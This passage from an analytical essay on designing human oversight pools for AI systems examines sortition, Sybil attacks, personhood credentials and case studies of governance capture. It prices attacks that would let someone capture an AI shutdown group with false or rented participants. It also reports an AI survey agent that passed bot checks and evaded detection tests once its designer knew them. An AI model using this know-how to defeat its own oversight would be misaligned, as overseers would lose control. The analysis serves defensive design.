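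The dispute shows that if a broad pool makes the final decision, a court may treat it as an organisation with legal duties, even if its members think of themselves as strangers who happen to vote. If an oversight group stopped an AI system, the developer or its customers might sue, and volunteers would be foolish to vote without knowing whether they could be liable. A law that set up such a group could protect members who vote in good faith, so they would not have to wait for a judge to protect them.

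#### Rescue or precedent

Supporters of the freeze argue that the attackers would have moved the money before the whole DAO could finish voting. Replying to the council's announcement, Robby Greenfield contrasted the council with Aave, whose governance could not adjust its lending rules fast enough during the same crisis. Another commenter praised the division of powers, in which the council froze the money and token holders would decide what happened to it.

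An AI oversight group could divide its powers in the same way. A small elected council could halt a system at once, and a larger group would decide whether to restart it. A mistaken halt would last only until the larger group met, but the council might lose voters' support if it made many mistakes.

Many critics objected that a network is not really decentralised if a dozen people can take money out of someone's account. Greenfield thought the freeze was right, but pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any account and that nothing limited this power to recovering stolen money. Other participants asked the council to publish rules on when it may act, who can ask it to, and what it must disclose afterwards. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), by the law firm Travers Smith, adds that investigators might trace stolen money to the wrong account,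 and a council would then take money from an innocent person.

The request for published rules is well founded and applies equally to AI. An oversight group that can stop a system for any reason will face pressure to use that power for unrelated purposes, such as punishing a company for its politics. Rules written in advance would give its members grounds to refuse.

Less than three weeks before the freeze, on 1 April, attackers took about $285 million in twelve minutes from Drift, a trading service on a different blockchain with its own security council. According to Travers Smith, they had posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to win trust. They eventually got the council's members to sign approvals in advance, which the attackers could then use as they wished. The members had not meant to betray anyone. Members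 of an AI oversight group should therefore be very wary of signing heartbeats or shutdown orders ahead of time, even when it is convenient.

The Arbitrum case is reasonable evidence that an elected group can agree on a drastic step and carry it out. It is weaker evidence that such a group could act fast enough to oversee AI, since two days would be far too long if a system were doing serious harm every hour. The council also had an easier question than an AI group might face. Everyone could trace the ETH on a public ledger, and law enforcement had advised on who held it, whereas experts may disagree about whether an AI system is dangerous.

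### Who runs the draw

Opponents of mixed admission say that ambitious people who can't pack the group directly will just try to control the lottery, the screening or the rules for entering the pool instead. In the IETF, for example, the president of the Internet Society, a related nonprofit, appoints the chair of the nominating committee, who runs the lottery.

Eastlake's method gives a dishonest chair very little chance to rig the draw, because anyone can repeat the calculation. The chair also does not vote on candidates, and the previous year's chair can ask for the current chair to be removed. A draw with quotas is harder to check, because the organisers must first find panels that meet the quotas.

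One answer is to publish a long list of panels, usually 1,000, and pick one by a live lottery. Baharav and Flanigan explain that volunteers can then work out their own chances by counting the panels they are on. But a dishonest organiser can give everyone an equal chance and still rig the result. Suppose there are 12,000 volunteers, 3,600 of them hostile, and the organiser puts each person on exactly one of 1,000 twelve-member panels. Everyone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a seat. But if the organiser knows who is hostile and puts nine of them on each of 400 panels, the hostile faction has a 40% chance of controlling the group, compared with 0.17% in an ordinary lottery.

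de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, offer a way to close this gap. Their algorithm gives every panel that satisfies the quotas the same chance. In principle, anyone could do this by drawing names at random, checking the quotas, and starting again until they were met, but that would take hopelessly long. The algorithm gets the same result by counting the possible panels efficiently, and it worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. The other eight had unusually many quotas. Once the organisers have set the quotas and closed the list of volunteers, they have no further choices to make about which panels are in the draw.

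The people running the selection still choose the quotas and decide who is eligible, so those decisions deserve the most scrutiny. The IETF requires volunteers to have attended three meetings. Attendance is recorded, so an official who rejected a qualified volunteer would be easy to catch, but anyone patient enough can qualify, including someone using twenty identities. Arbitrum relies on compliance checks by a foundation, which can catch a suspicious candidate who has met every formal condition but can also remove a legitimate critic.

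A designer could combine open entry with screening by letting the screener reject a candidate only on published grounds, with written reasons and an appeal to people whom the screener did not appoint. The pool would need to close and all appeals end before the random draw. If an appeal were still open after the draw, everyone would know whether that candidate had won a seat, so the people hearing the appeal would be deciding who sits in the group.

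## Can false participants be kept out of an open pool?

The fairness of a lottery or election depends on its list of names, so an open pool needs a way to check that each name belongs to a different person. Douceur studied this problem in networks of strangers' computers in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, an attacker can always pose as several participants, except under conditions he thought no large system could meet.

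### Identity without an authority

In Douceur's model, participants communicate only by broadcasting messages. Honest participants present one identity each, while attackers present as many as they can. An identity can be as simple as a cryptographic key, like the keys that sign heartbeats. The model's network is safer than the real internet because every message arrives within a fixed time and nobody can forge a signature or disrupt communication. Designers of real systems should therefore worry about an attack that works in the model.

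A person can check whether two keys belong to different people by asking an authority, testing the owners directly, or relying on other participants to vouch for them. Douceur analyzes how the last two methods perform without an authority.

A direct test has to use a task that one participant can't do twice at once, such as solving a computing puzzle within a minute. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest member's device, so an attacker with 1,000 times that device's power can pass as 1,000 members. Everyone must also take the test at the same moment. If members can choose any minute in an hour, the same attacker can reuse that computing power 60 times and pass as 60,000 members.

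Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for them, five dishonest members can vouch for as many invented people as they like. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even one attacker with an ordinary device can show a different identity to each separate group of five. With 10,000 honest members, the attacker gets 2,000 identities, each vouched for by five of them.

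Without an authority, a system would need participants with nearly equal resources, all of whom test each other at the same time, and each newcomer would need more participants to vouch for them than there are attackers in the whole system. However, Douceur did not show that an authority would succeed. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that he gives no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check this by hand or in person, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

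The result also concerns computers that exchange messages, and one computer can be a thousand times as powerful as another. A person can't be in two places at once, so "pseudonym parties" have everyone attend an event at the same time and give each person present one anonymous token. If the pool holds parties in several cities, the organisers in each city have to trust the others not to hand out extra tokens. Idena, a blockchain project, attempts something similar online. Its members all solve picture puzzles in the same two-minute window, which leaves one person little time to solve them for a second account.

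### Computing power and deposits

Bitcoin ties influence to computing work, so an owner gains nothing by splitting one machine's work among a thousand identities. An oversight pool could do the same by requiring a solved computing puzzle with every heartbeat. No official would decide who may join, though people with old phones or expensive electricity might drop out.

Computing power is about the worst resource to require of participants when the aim is to restrain AI companies, because influence would go to whoever had the most computers, which is probably the company under oversight. A developer with 30,000 chips could supply the 30,000 false participants needed in the earlier example with a 75% threshold, even if each chip were no better at the puzzle than a phone.

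An oversight pool could instead ask for a deposit, as Ethereum does. Even $100 would be too much for many people, but an attacker could register 30,000 names for $3 million and get the money back on leaving. At 5% interest, the attacker would lose $150,000 for a year's membership. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Personhood credentials* that payment barriers in general burden poorer users most and do too little against abuse that is profitable enough.

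Confiscating deposits would make an attack more expensive, but the software would first have to detect an offence. Ethereum's software can prove that a member signed two contradictory votes, but software could not distinguish a false participant who sends a heartbeat from an honest member who is satisfied. A person would have to investigate and decide, and that person would be a gatekeeper with the power to fine members for their votes.

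### Friends of friends

Some systems look for false accounts by examining who vouches for whom. An attacker can easily invent thousands of accounts that vouch for one another, but may struggle to get real people to vouch for them. These systems therefore look for big clusters with few links to everyone else, and limit how many accounts they accept across those links. If a system accepted ten accounts per link, an attacker would need 3,000 links to real people to add 30,000 false participants.

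This works less well against many small clusters, which can look like families or clubs. Real social networks may also be less well connected than the software assumes. An attacker might pay members to vouch, or have AI-run accounts befriend them over several months. Honest people who know nobody in the pool may be unable to join, which is a serious flaw if the pool is meant to represent everyone at risk. The founding members become gatekeepers in practice, because every chain of vouching begins with them.

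### One credential per person

A personhood credential is meant to make each additional identity require another real person. Under Adler and colleagues' definition, an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, and nobody can trace how the holder uses it, even if the issuer and the websites that accept it share their records.

To enrol, a person gives the issuer evidence that depends on the physical world, such as a passport or an in-person visit to an office. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential, then puts one on their phone. When the person registers with an oversight pool, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The phone also produces a pseudonym that is always the same for this pool but different for every other service. If the person tries to register a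 second key, the pool recognises the pseudonym and refuses. The pool can also expel a member for misconduct and stop them from rejoining, without learning their name.

According to Adler and colleagues, the scheme relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person face to face or break modern cryptography. People can still lose or sell a credential, so it has to expire or its holder has to prove their identity again from time to time.

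Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, each limited to one credential per person, so that nobody depends on a single institution. This suits a social network, which can tolerate one person having a few accounts, but in a vote it would let one person cast several ballots. If the pool accepted credentials from five issuers, 6,000 accomplices could register 30,000 times while honest members registered once each. The pool could avoid this by accepting credentials from only one issuer, but that issuer would then decide who could join.

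Such an issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. The privacy that protects real members would make the fakes hard to find later, so Adler and colleagues suggest regular outside audits. A hostile government could also deny credentials to dissidents. A scheme based on passports would exclude the roughly 850 million people who have no official identity document. Unlike a vetting committee, an issuer doesn't judge whether applicants are competent or independent, but the pool is still open only to people it recognises.

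By 2026 several systems of this general kind were in use. World ID, developed by Tools for Humanity, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb, turns each scan into a code and checks that the code hasn't been enrolled before. This excludes people who live far from an Orb or don't want a company to scan their eyes. BrightID uses social connections, and the government of British Columbia has a "Person Credential". Adler and colleagues list several of these systems but don't assess whether they meet the two requirements in the definition. Even if a system handed out cryptocurrency fairly, that would be limited evidence that it could protect an oversight pool, since an attacker might gain far more by controlling an AI system.

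### Real people for hire

A credential proves that a person enrolled, but not that the same person is still using it. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever services let people use one credential without limit. People would pass the check and hand the accounts to software, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve a CAPTCHA puzzle. If each credential allowed only one registration, an attacker would need a new person for every false participant.

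Sellers already advertise accounts that seem to have passed identity checks. *SecuritySnack*, a blog post by the security company DomainTools, describes a Chinese-language site that sells TikTok accounts wholesale, some of them labelled as real-name verified. DomainTools takes this label to mean that the accounts have passed China's national identity check. The advertisement doesn't prove that the accounts work, but it suggests that buyers want them.

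There seems to be no good figure for what people would charge to rent out a credential that lets them vote on an AI system. At an assumed price of $10 a month each, renting 30,000 credentials would cost $300,000 a month. That is about five hours' revenue for the smallest company the AI Kill Switch Act would cover, one that earns $500 million a year from its system, and an even smaller share of revenue for larger companies.

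An issuer could make rented credentials less reliable by letting holders cancel and replace them. A holder could then take the attacker's money and cancel the credential the next day. But if replacing a credential is too easy, the issuer may struggle to enforce its limit of one per person. Frequent in-person checks would make renting harder, but they would also drive away honest members who live far from an office or can't take time off work.

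Renting identities from thousands of real people at least brings back the risk that one of them will go to the press. A personhood check can therefore be worth having even if it only leads attackers to bribe real people instead of inventing false ones.

Honest members may also let software decide for them without any bribe. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. The participants came from Prolific, a survey company that checks identity documents. Some may have had innocent reasons, but the researchers could not tell from the identity check whether participants had written their own answers. A member of an oversight pool could similarly let an AI assistant decide whether to keep sending heartbeats.

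### Eighteen million comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped broadband companies from favouring some internet traffic. It received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that 18 million were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

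A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC on net neutrality, or just under 50 cents each, WNKY's *NY AG* reports. New York Attorney General Letitia James said that marketing companies had lured people to their websites with free gifts, taken their identities and made up comments in their names (quoted in WBFO's *AG report*, 2021). About 7.7 million more apparently came from a single college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

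Checking names against a public register could have caught comments submitted under invented names, but not fake comments submitted under the names of real people. A credential that each person had to use themselves would have made both kinds of fake comment much harder to submit.

The fake comments were spam, which mainly wastes readers' attention. The FCC did not have to side with the majority, and the merit of an argument doesn't depend on how many people make it. With 82% of the comments fake, someone reading at random would have needed to read five or six on average to find a real one. An open alarm line for AI systems could still work under those conditions with enough staff or decent filters.

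False votes change the outcome directly, and more careful reading can't fix that. If all 18 million had been heartbeats for keeping a system running, they would have met a 75% threshold without any real support. A filter that catches nine fakes in ten may be good enough for alarms but not for votes, because an attacker who needs 30,000 false participants can make 300,000 attempts.

### The price of a phone number

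Most online platforms check new users by texting a code to their phone. This brings back an authority, the phone companies that issue the numbers. Douceur warned that when a system relies on another organization's checks, changes that seem unrelated to security can weaken them. Phone companies have little reason to care whether one customer has a thousand numbers, and vendors exploit this by keeping racks of SIM cards, receiving codes on them and selling the codes to people who want false accounts.

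*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduces an index that tracks daily prices for these codes in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The researchers found 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most traffic and used four at a time to calculate prices. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025, which can be used to calculate the cost of the earlier attacks on a pool of 10,000 honest members.

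| Country of the phone number | Price per code | 30,000 false participants, to keep the system on | 3,334 false participants, to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | $0.10 | $3,000 | $333 |
| US | $0.26 | $7,800 | $867 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $97,200 | $10,802 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $147,900 | $16,437 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM costs and photo ID rules. But strict rules in one country would do little to protect a pool open to the whole world, because an attacker would use phone numbers from the cheapest country the pool accepted.

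These figures leave out some costs. When the researchers tried to verify false US Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked only 21% of the time, while those from another worked over 90% of the time. If the attacker had to pay for failures at the average US price, 30,000 working accounts would cost about $37,000 from the first vendor and under $9,000 from the second. Demand can also push prices up. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram codes and 15% for WhatsApp codes. But vendors hold millions of US and UK codes, so an order for 30,000 would use only a small share of their stock.

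Community Notes also requires a phone number, but a verification code for an X account costs about ten cents on average. Its other requirement, six months on the platform, may do more to deter an attacker in a hurry, though anyone willing to wait can register the accounts in advance.

### Software that answers like a person

If accounts are so cheap, a pool might instead test whether a human is behind each one. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI survey-taker built to find out how well such tests work. It used OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, and a prompt of about 500 words. The software gave each simulated respondent an age, income, education and home state, remembered its earlier answers, and imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention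 checks, questions designed to catch bots and careless people. When one question told humans to type 17 and AI systems to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

Westwood showed that an AI system could complete a survey convincingly, but the system did not have to open an account and keep up a believable history for months while a platform compared its device and behaviour with everyone else's. A study by Prolific gives some support to that kind of defence. Its checker caught all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had completed, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The lead author works for Prolific, and 124 people is a small sample. A checker that wrongly flagged 1% of people would still have a 29% chance of flagging nobody in a sample that size. In a pool of 10,000, it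 would turn away about 100 honest members.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, put 12 detection tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to various AI agents and to respondents on seven online platforms. Five of the tests separated people from agents well, including one that measured typing rhythm and others that hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. On the platforms, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in answers, so the 41% does not measure the share of AI agents.

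The tests caught every response from six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey. They caught none from an agent whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them. However, that designer did not try to beat the CAPTCHA-style test, because doing so would have broken web browsers' terms of use. Each survey took that agent 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23, while human participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use the agent to make money from surveys.

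Someone who wants to control an AI system has a different budget. At $6.23 each, 30,000 false participants would cost about $187,000. Monthly tests would raise that to $2.2 million a year, but would also shrink the honest membership. If 2.4% of honest members failed each test by chance, about a quarter would fail at least once a year. The pool's operators would also have to keep the tests secret or change them constantly, which is hard to reconcile with admission rules that anyone can inspect.

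AI agents also make it easier to run false identities once those identities have joined a pool. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 on agents that had used fake identities. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, one person could register many agents, so the number of accounts was weak evidence of how many people were behind them. An oversight pool that counted accounts would have the same problem.

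### Measuring an attack

Both sides of this dispute argue largely from prices in other markets. A designer needs to know how much it would cost a well-funded attacker to get a false participant into a real pool with real checks. Surveys come closest to providing that figure, but survey respondents don't have to withstand months of scrutiny.

A practice pool that controlled nothing important could supply a better one. Its operators could publish their rules and pay outside teams for each false participant that was still a member after three months. The teams would be free to use AI, buy phone codes and rent real people's credentials. They would also need to know the tests, since that knowledge made all the difference to the survey agents. The results should include how many honest applicants failed the checks or gave up, because losing them makes an attack cheaper. At a 75% threshold, keeping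 the system on takes three false participants for every honest member, so the bill is:

cost of the attack = 3 × honest members × cost per false participant

A check that doubled the cost of each false participant but drove away half the honest members would achieve nothing.

The results would then have to be compared with what an attacker could gain. A company that earns $500 million a year from a system makes about $1.37 million a day. In a pool with 10,000 honest members, each false participant would have to cost more than $46 for the attack to cost more than the revenue from keeping the system on for one extra day. For the attack to cost more than a full year's revenue, each would have to cost nearly $17,000. If determined teams could get false participants in for a few dollars each, an open pool should only raise alarms, and a group that is harder to fake should vote. If each one cost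 thousands of dollars and few honest people were turned away, the case against letting the pool vote would be much weaker.

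## Which groups are easier for a coordinated actor to capture?

An attacker who cannot create fake members can still buy votes, spend years earning a trusted role, or deceive people who already hold one. The best-documented examples come from blockchain projects and volunteer communities, and none involved an AI system. In most blockchain cases the attacker wanted money, and people noticed when it went missing. Someone who captured an AI oversight group would probably want to control a decision instead, so these cases are better evidence of how attackers gain control than of how soon anyone would notice.

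### Votes that anyone can buy

Beanstalk issued a cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady value, and holders of its voting tokens governed the project. An emergency rule let a two-thirds vote pass a change after 24 hours. On 17 April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid in a single transaction. The loan gave the attacker enough votes to approve a proposal that handed over the project's funds. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the attacker briefly held 80% of the vote. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on blockchain organisations, estimates the damage at $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million.

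The 24-hour wait gave members time to read the proposal, but they could not tell who would vote on it, because the attacker acquired the decisive votes only at the end. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) describes the proposal as a seemingly innocent suggestion to donate money to Ukraine. According to *Beanstalk Farms Lost $182 Million Due To The Governance Mechanism* (2022), Beanstalk offered the attacker 10% of the stolen money for returning the rest. It relaunched that August and introduced a small group of key holders as a human safeguard.

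An oversight pool could block borrowed votes by counting only members who had joined well before anyone called the vote. That would not stop an attacker willing to hold voting power for weeks, as a group of investors did at Compound, a lending service governed by holders of its COMP token.

In July 2024 the group, known as the Golden Boys and led by a pseudonymous investor called Humpy, asked Compound's token holders to put 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, into a scheme the group controlled. The version proposed on 15 July lost by 578,660 votes to 118,530, according to Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024). The group tried again with Proposal 289 and won on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reports that the group had bought enough tokens on the open market to win.

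The opposition had grown by about 55,000 votes between the two proposals, but the group's side had grown by about 564,000. At roughly $48 a token, the price implied by the $24 million valuation, the group's extra votes were worth about $27 million in COMP. Some of those votes may have come from allies rather than purchases. Anyone who bought tokens could sell them afterwards, so the votes cost much less than the tokens' price.

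Low turnout made the win cheaper. COMP has a fixed supply of 10 million tokens, including some that are never voted. Holders cast only about 13% of the supply on Proposal 289, so a bloc needed about $32 million worth for a majority. If holders had voted half of all tokens, the bloc would have needed about $120 million worth, even before its own buying pushed up the price.

Rekt's *The Humpy Dance* counts just 57 voting addresses, which may have belonged to fewer than 57 people. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* linked several addresses to Humpy in an earlier dispute at Balancer, another blockchain service, because they had all opposed a proposal to end one of Humpy's profitable schemes.

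The Golden Boys never received the $24 million. Their opponents had proposed letting a small group of key holders cancel decisions that token holders had passed. Unchained reported that the Golden Boys agreed to rescind their proposal in exchange for a new product that would pay returns to COMP holders. That concession might encourage others to try something similar.

Whether this was capture or an ordinary election victory depends on what the winners intended. *SoK* treats forming a majority as an attack when some token holders do it to take control for themselves. It contrasts this with DigixDAO, whose voters dissolved the organisation and returned its ETH to all token holders. The Golden Boys said their scheme would earn money for COMP holders in general, but it would also have given the group significant control over the funds.

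### A disputed answer at Polymarket

The evidence of capture is weaker in a dispute at Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. When bettors challenge a result, holders of a token called UMA vote on the answer. In March 2025, a $7 million market asked whether the United States and Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal by the end of the month. They did not, but the market settled as "yes".

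Many users blamed a large UMA holder. One account among the five largest voters held about 1.3 million tokens. A security researcher quoted by Cointelegraph claimed on social media that one person had cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, a quarter of the total. This is not an official count. Even if it is right, other people cast the remaining three-quarters, and many of them must also have voted "yes". UMA fined voters in the minority, so a small holder who expected a large one to win had a reason to vote the same way.

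*Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* found no sign that anyone had made a large profit. Polymarket admitted that the market had settled too soon but let the result stand and refused refunds (Malwa, 2025). The episode shows that a few large voters can worry everyone else, though it is unclear whether these voters coordinated.

UMA later let only approved users propose outcomes for Polymarket's markets. This may have reduced the number of wrong answers that reached a vote, but anyone could still buy tokens and vote on a dispute. In December 2025 token holders were voting again, on a $59 million market about whether Polymarket had launched its US platform, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). An AI oversight group that vetted the experts who write its monitoring reports, but let anyone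 vote on the reports, would have the same gap.

### Slow entry into trusted roles

A faction that wants to control Wikipedia has to win positions of trust, because it cannot buy votes. Anyone can edit, but only administrators can block other users, and officials called bureaucrats appoint the administrators. On the Croatian-language edition, a group of nationalists took over these roles and kept them for about a decade. They blocked critics and played down war crimes convictions. In an assessment commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, an outside expert called the episode "project capture" (Smallbones, 2021, *Croatian Wikipedia*).

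*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) uses 15 interviews to reconstruct how the group did it. The founding editors became much less active between 2005 and 2007. For a time, one of their successors was "practically the only active bureaucrat", so anyone who wanted a senior role needed that person's favour. A second leader installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, who can see technical data showing when one person runs several accounts. One of the checkusers later fabricated this data, and the group used false accounts to rig elections for administrators. An oversight group whose voting members also controlled its identity checks would be exposed to the same kind of fraud.

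The Serbian edition began in similar conditions but developed differently. Its founders gave administrator powers to anyone who edited for a month and bureaucrat powers to anyone who stayed for two. This produced a large and politically mixed leadership before any faction could shut others out. The edition also adopted rules for removing administrators and limited voting in administrator elections to people with enough recent edits and an active account at least three months old. The study concludes that a project is safest when it has both open routes to power and formal limits on that power, and that a project with only one of them is at medium risk.

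This is useful evidence because the two editions had so much in common, but it is only one comparison. The researchers were not fluent in the languages, and two former administrators accused of leading the capture did not reply to them. Serbian also has more native speakers, which gave its edition more potential editors regardless of its rules.

Serbian Wikipedia may not be such a clear success either. On 30 March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six of its prominent editors from all Wikimedia projects, without publishing its reasons. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) describes years of complaints about nationalist bias on the site, but also quotes an experienced editor who said the six had no apparent connection and held differing political views. Without the Foundation's reasons, outsiders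 cannot tell whether it broke up a faction or removed unrelated people.

The capture of Croatian Wikipedia ended only after outsiders intervened. Editors had complained since about 2007, but the administrators they complained about could block them, and Wikimedia's complaints process failed for years. Participants in a wider Wikimedia discussion banned the group's leader in November 2020. The 2021 assessment still warned that banned administrators might return under new names. If no outside body can overrule an AI oversight group, members who lose control of it may have no way to get it back.

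An attacker may need to persuade only one person, as happened with XZ Utils, free compression software used on many Linux computers. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing improvements. The following year, several accounts with little other history complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Collin gradually gave Tan more responsibility, including the power to publish new versions. In early 2024 Tan released versions with a hidden way into computers that installed them.

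Investigators widely suspect that the impatient accounts belonged to Tan or to accomplices, but nobody has proved it. If the suspicion is correct, these false participants had no votes, but they only needed to convince one overworked man that his users had lost patience.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the hidden code in March 2024 while looking into slow logins. Developers withdrew the affected versions before most Linux users had installed them, and there is no known loss. The project's openness had let Tan in, but it also allowed Freund, who had no role in the project, to inspect the software and warn everyone.

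### Small groups of key holders

An attacker can capture a vetted group by stealing its members' keys. Ronin, a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity, let money leave its main fund only if five of nine key holders signed. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, held four of the keys. It could also sign for a fifth holder, the Axie DAO, because nobody had withdrawn the temporary permission the DAO gave it in November 2021. In March 2022 attackers broke into Sky Mavis, obtained all five signatures and took roughly $600 million. Nobody noticed for six days, until a customer could not make a withdrawal.

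An attacker was supposed to need keys from five of the group's nine members, but compromising one company, Sky Mavis, was enough. If nine independent holders each had a 10% chance of losing a key to an attacker, the chance of losing at least five would be about 0.09%. If one company with the same 10% risk can sign for five, the chance rises to 10%. Sky Mavis later repaid its users with help from investors and added more key holders, but investigators recovered only a small part of the stolen money.

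At Drift, the trading service that lost about $285 million in April 2026, attackers needed approval from only two of five council members. Drift described the result as a "rapid takeover" of the council's powers, according to Garcia (2026), but the attackers had first spent six months posing as a trading firm to win people's trust.

Six days before the theft, Drift had also removed the waiting period between approval and action. TRM Labs, a blockchain investigation company, told The Hacker News (2026) that this "eliminated the protocol's last line of defense". With a delay, somebody might have spotted the transfer and cancelled it.

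Requiring three of five signatures instead of two might have helped a lot. If each member independently has a 10% chance of falling for a deception, an attacker gets at least two signatures about 8% of the time and at least three about 0.9%. But a deception that fools one member may well fool others, so the real benefit of a third signature would probably be smaller.

*Drift Attributes $280mn Exploit to North Korean Hackers, Outlines Security Overhaul* reports that the security company Mandiant blamed a North Korean group for the exploit. US authorities had also blamed North Korean hackers for the Ronin theft. Drift froze its remaining functions and set up a recovery pool for its users, but Value the Markets' *Drift Protocol Secures Funding Amid Major Security Breach* noted that support from Tether, a cryptocurrency company, came to less than half of the stolen amount.

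### Cheap votes and short lists

The table sets out what an attacker needed in each case. The Polymarket entry remains disputed.

| Case | Who could gain power | What control required | Time taken | Loss | Undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk, 2022 | Anyone with tokens, even borrowed ones | Two-thirds of votes | About a day | $182 million | No |
| Compound, 2024 | Anyone with tokens | A majority of votes cast | 13 days from the 15 July proposal | None, with $24 million at stake | Yes, through a deal |
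| Polymarket and UMA, 2025 | Anyone with tokens | Enough votes to uphold "yes" | Unclear | Bets on "no" in a $7 million market | No |
| Croatian Wikipedia | Editors whom insiders favoured | A few senior roles | Several years | About a decade of biased articles | Yes, by outsiders |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Anyone the maintainer trusted | One person's trust | More than two years | None known | Yes, before wide use |
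| Ronin, 2022 | Approved key holders | 5 of 9 keys | Unclear | Roughly $600 million | No, though users were repaid |
| Drift, 2026 | Approved council members | 2 of 5 approvals | Six months | About $285 million | No, with partial compensation |

Attackers captured open votes quickly because they could buy or borrow what they needed without winning anyone's trust. The price depended on how many votes opponents cast, so members who didn't bother to vote made an attack cheaper. If a large pool has a small, predictable turnout, an attacker can work out the budget in advance.

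An attacker can use a short list of key holders to decide whom to approach. At Drift, thieves spent six months working on a handful of people, which would make no sense against ten thousand. A government or company that wanted to control an AI system could plan much further ahead than that.

After an attack, groups often turn to a small committee of key holders, a design that has failed elsewhere. Beanstalk added such a committee, and Compound's members proposed giving one the power to cancel votes. The committee can block a bought majority, but it also means attackers have only a few people to deceive.

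Waiting periods are a less risky remedy, except when a group needs to stop a system that is already causing harm. An AI oversight group could safely delay changes to its membership or voting rules, or the restart of a halted system, which would give members time to discover a takeover.

### Groups missing from the record

These cases cannot show how often each kind of group is captured, because nobody has counted the groups that were never captured. Suppose researchers know of ten captures among organisations that use open votes and ten among those that rely on a few key holders. If 100 organisations use open votes and 1,000 rely on key holders, the capture rate is ten times as high for open votes, but if the totals were reversed, it would be ten times as high for key holders.

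Even a long record without a known capture is limited evidence that a group is hard to capture. ICANN's key holders have signed for the internet's root since 2010 with no known capture. If such a group had a 17% chance of capture every year, it would still have about a 5% chance of going 16 years without being captured. The real risk is probably far lower, but one group's history is not enough to establish that.

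The known cases also exclude captures that nobody has discovered, and some kinds are easier to hide than others. A blockchain vote leaves a public record, and a theft eventually leaves someone unable to withdraw their money. A captured oversight group that kept a dangerous AI system running would send the same heartbeats as a group that honestly approved of it. If people discover 80% of captured votes but only 20% of captured key-holding groups, equal numbers of known cases would mean that four times as many key-holding groups as votes had been captured.

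The size of the losses is also a poor guide to how easily a group can be captured. Ronin lost about three times as much as Beanstalk partly because it held more money. Attackers also choose valuable targets, so if the projects with the most money tend to use small groups of key holders, those groups will look more dangerous than they are.

### Does openness or vetting prevent capture?

Beanstalk and Compound count against the claim that openness prevents capture. Defenders of open pools can fairly reply that both projects let people buy votes. A rule of one vote per person would have prevented the Beanstalk attack. At Compound it would have made buying tokens pointless, but turnout was so low that Humpy might have needed only a few dozen allies. Only 57 addresses voted, and even if each belonged to a different person, 29 people would have been a majority.

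A coordinated actor can also recruit real people. In June 2026 Wikipedia's English-language editors banned its co-founder Larry Sanger, who had publicised a proposal about the site's internal policies to 93,000 followers on X. Wikipedia forbids canvassing outsiders to influence its votes, as Hassan explains in *A Wikipedia founder is barred from editing articles on the site*. In a pool where 1,000 members usually vote and a simple majority decides, 1,001 recruits, or about 1.1% of a following the size of Sanger's, would outvote them all. A personhood check would admit these recruits because they are real people.

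A ban on canvassing helps against organised recruitment, but whoever enforces it becomes a gatekeeper, because they have to judge why people joined to tell capture from participation. Sanger complained that he had received no due process. People who join because a public figure has alerted them to a problem may see themselves as exactly the kind of member an open pool is for. National campaigns, for instance, signed up voters for ICANN's online election in 2000.

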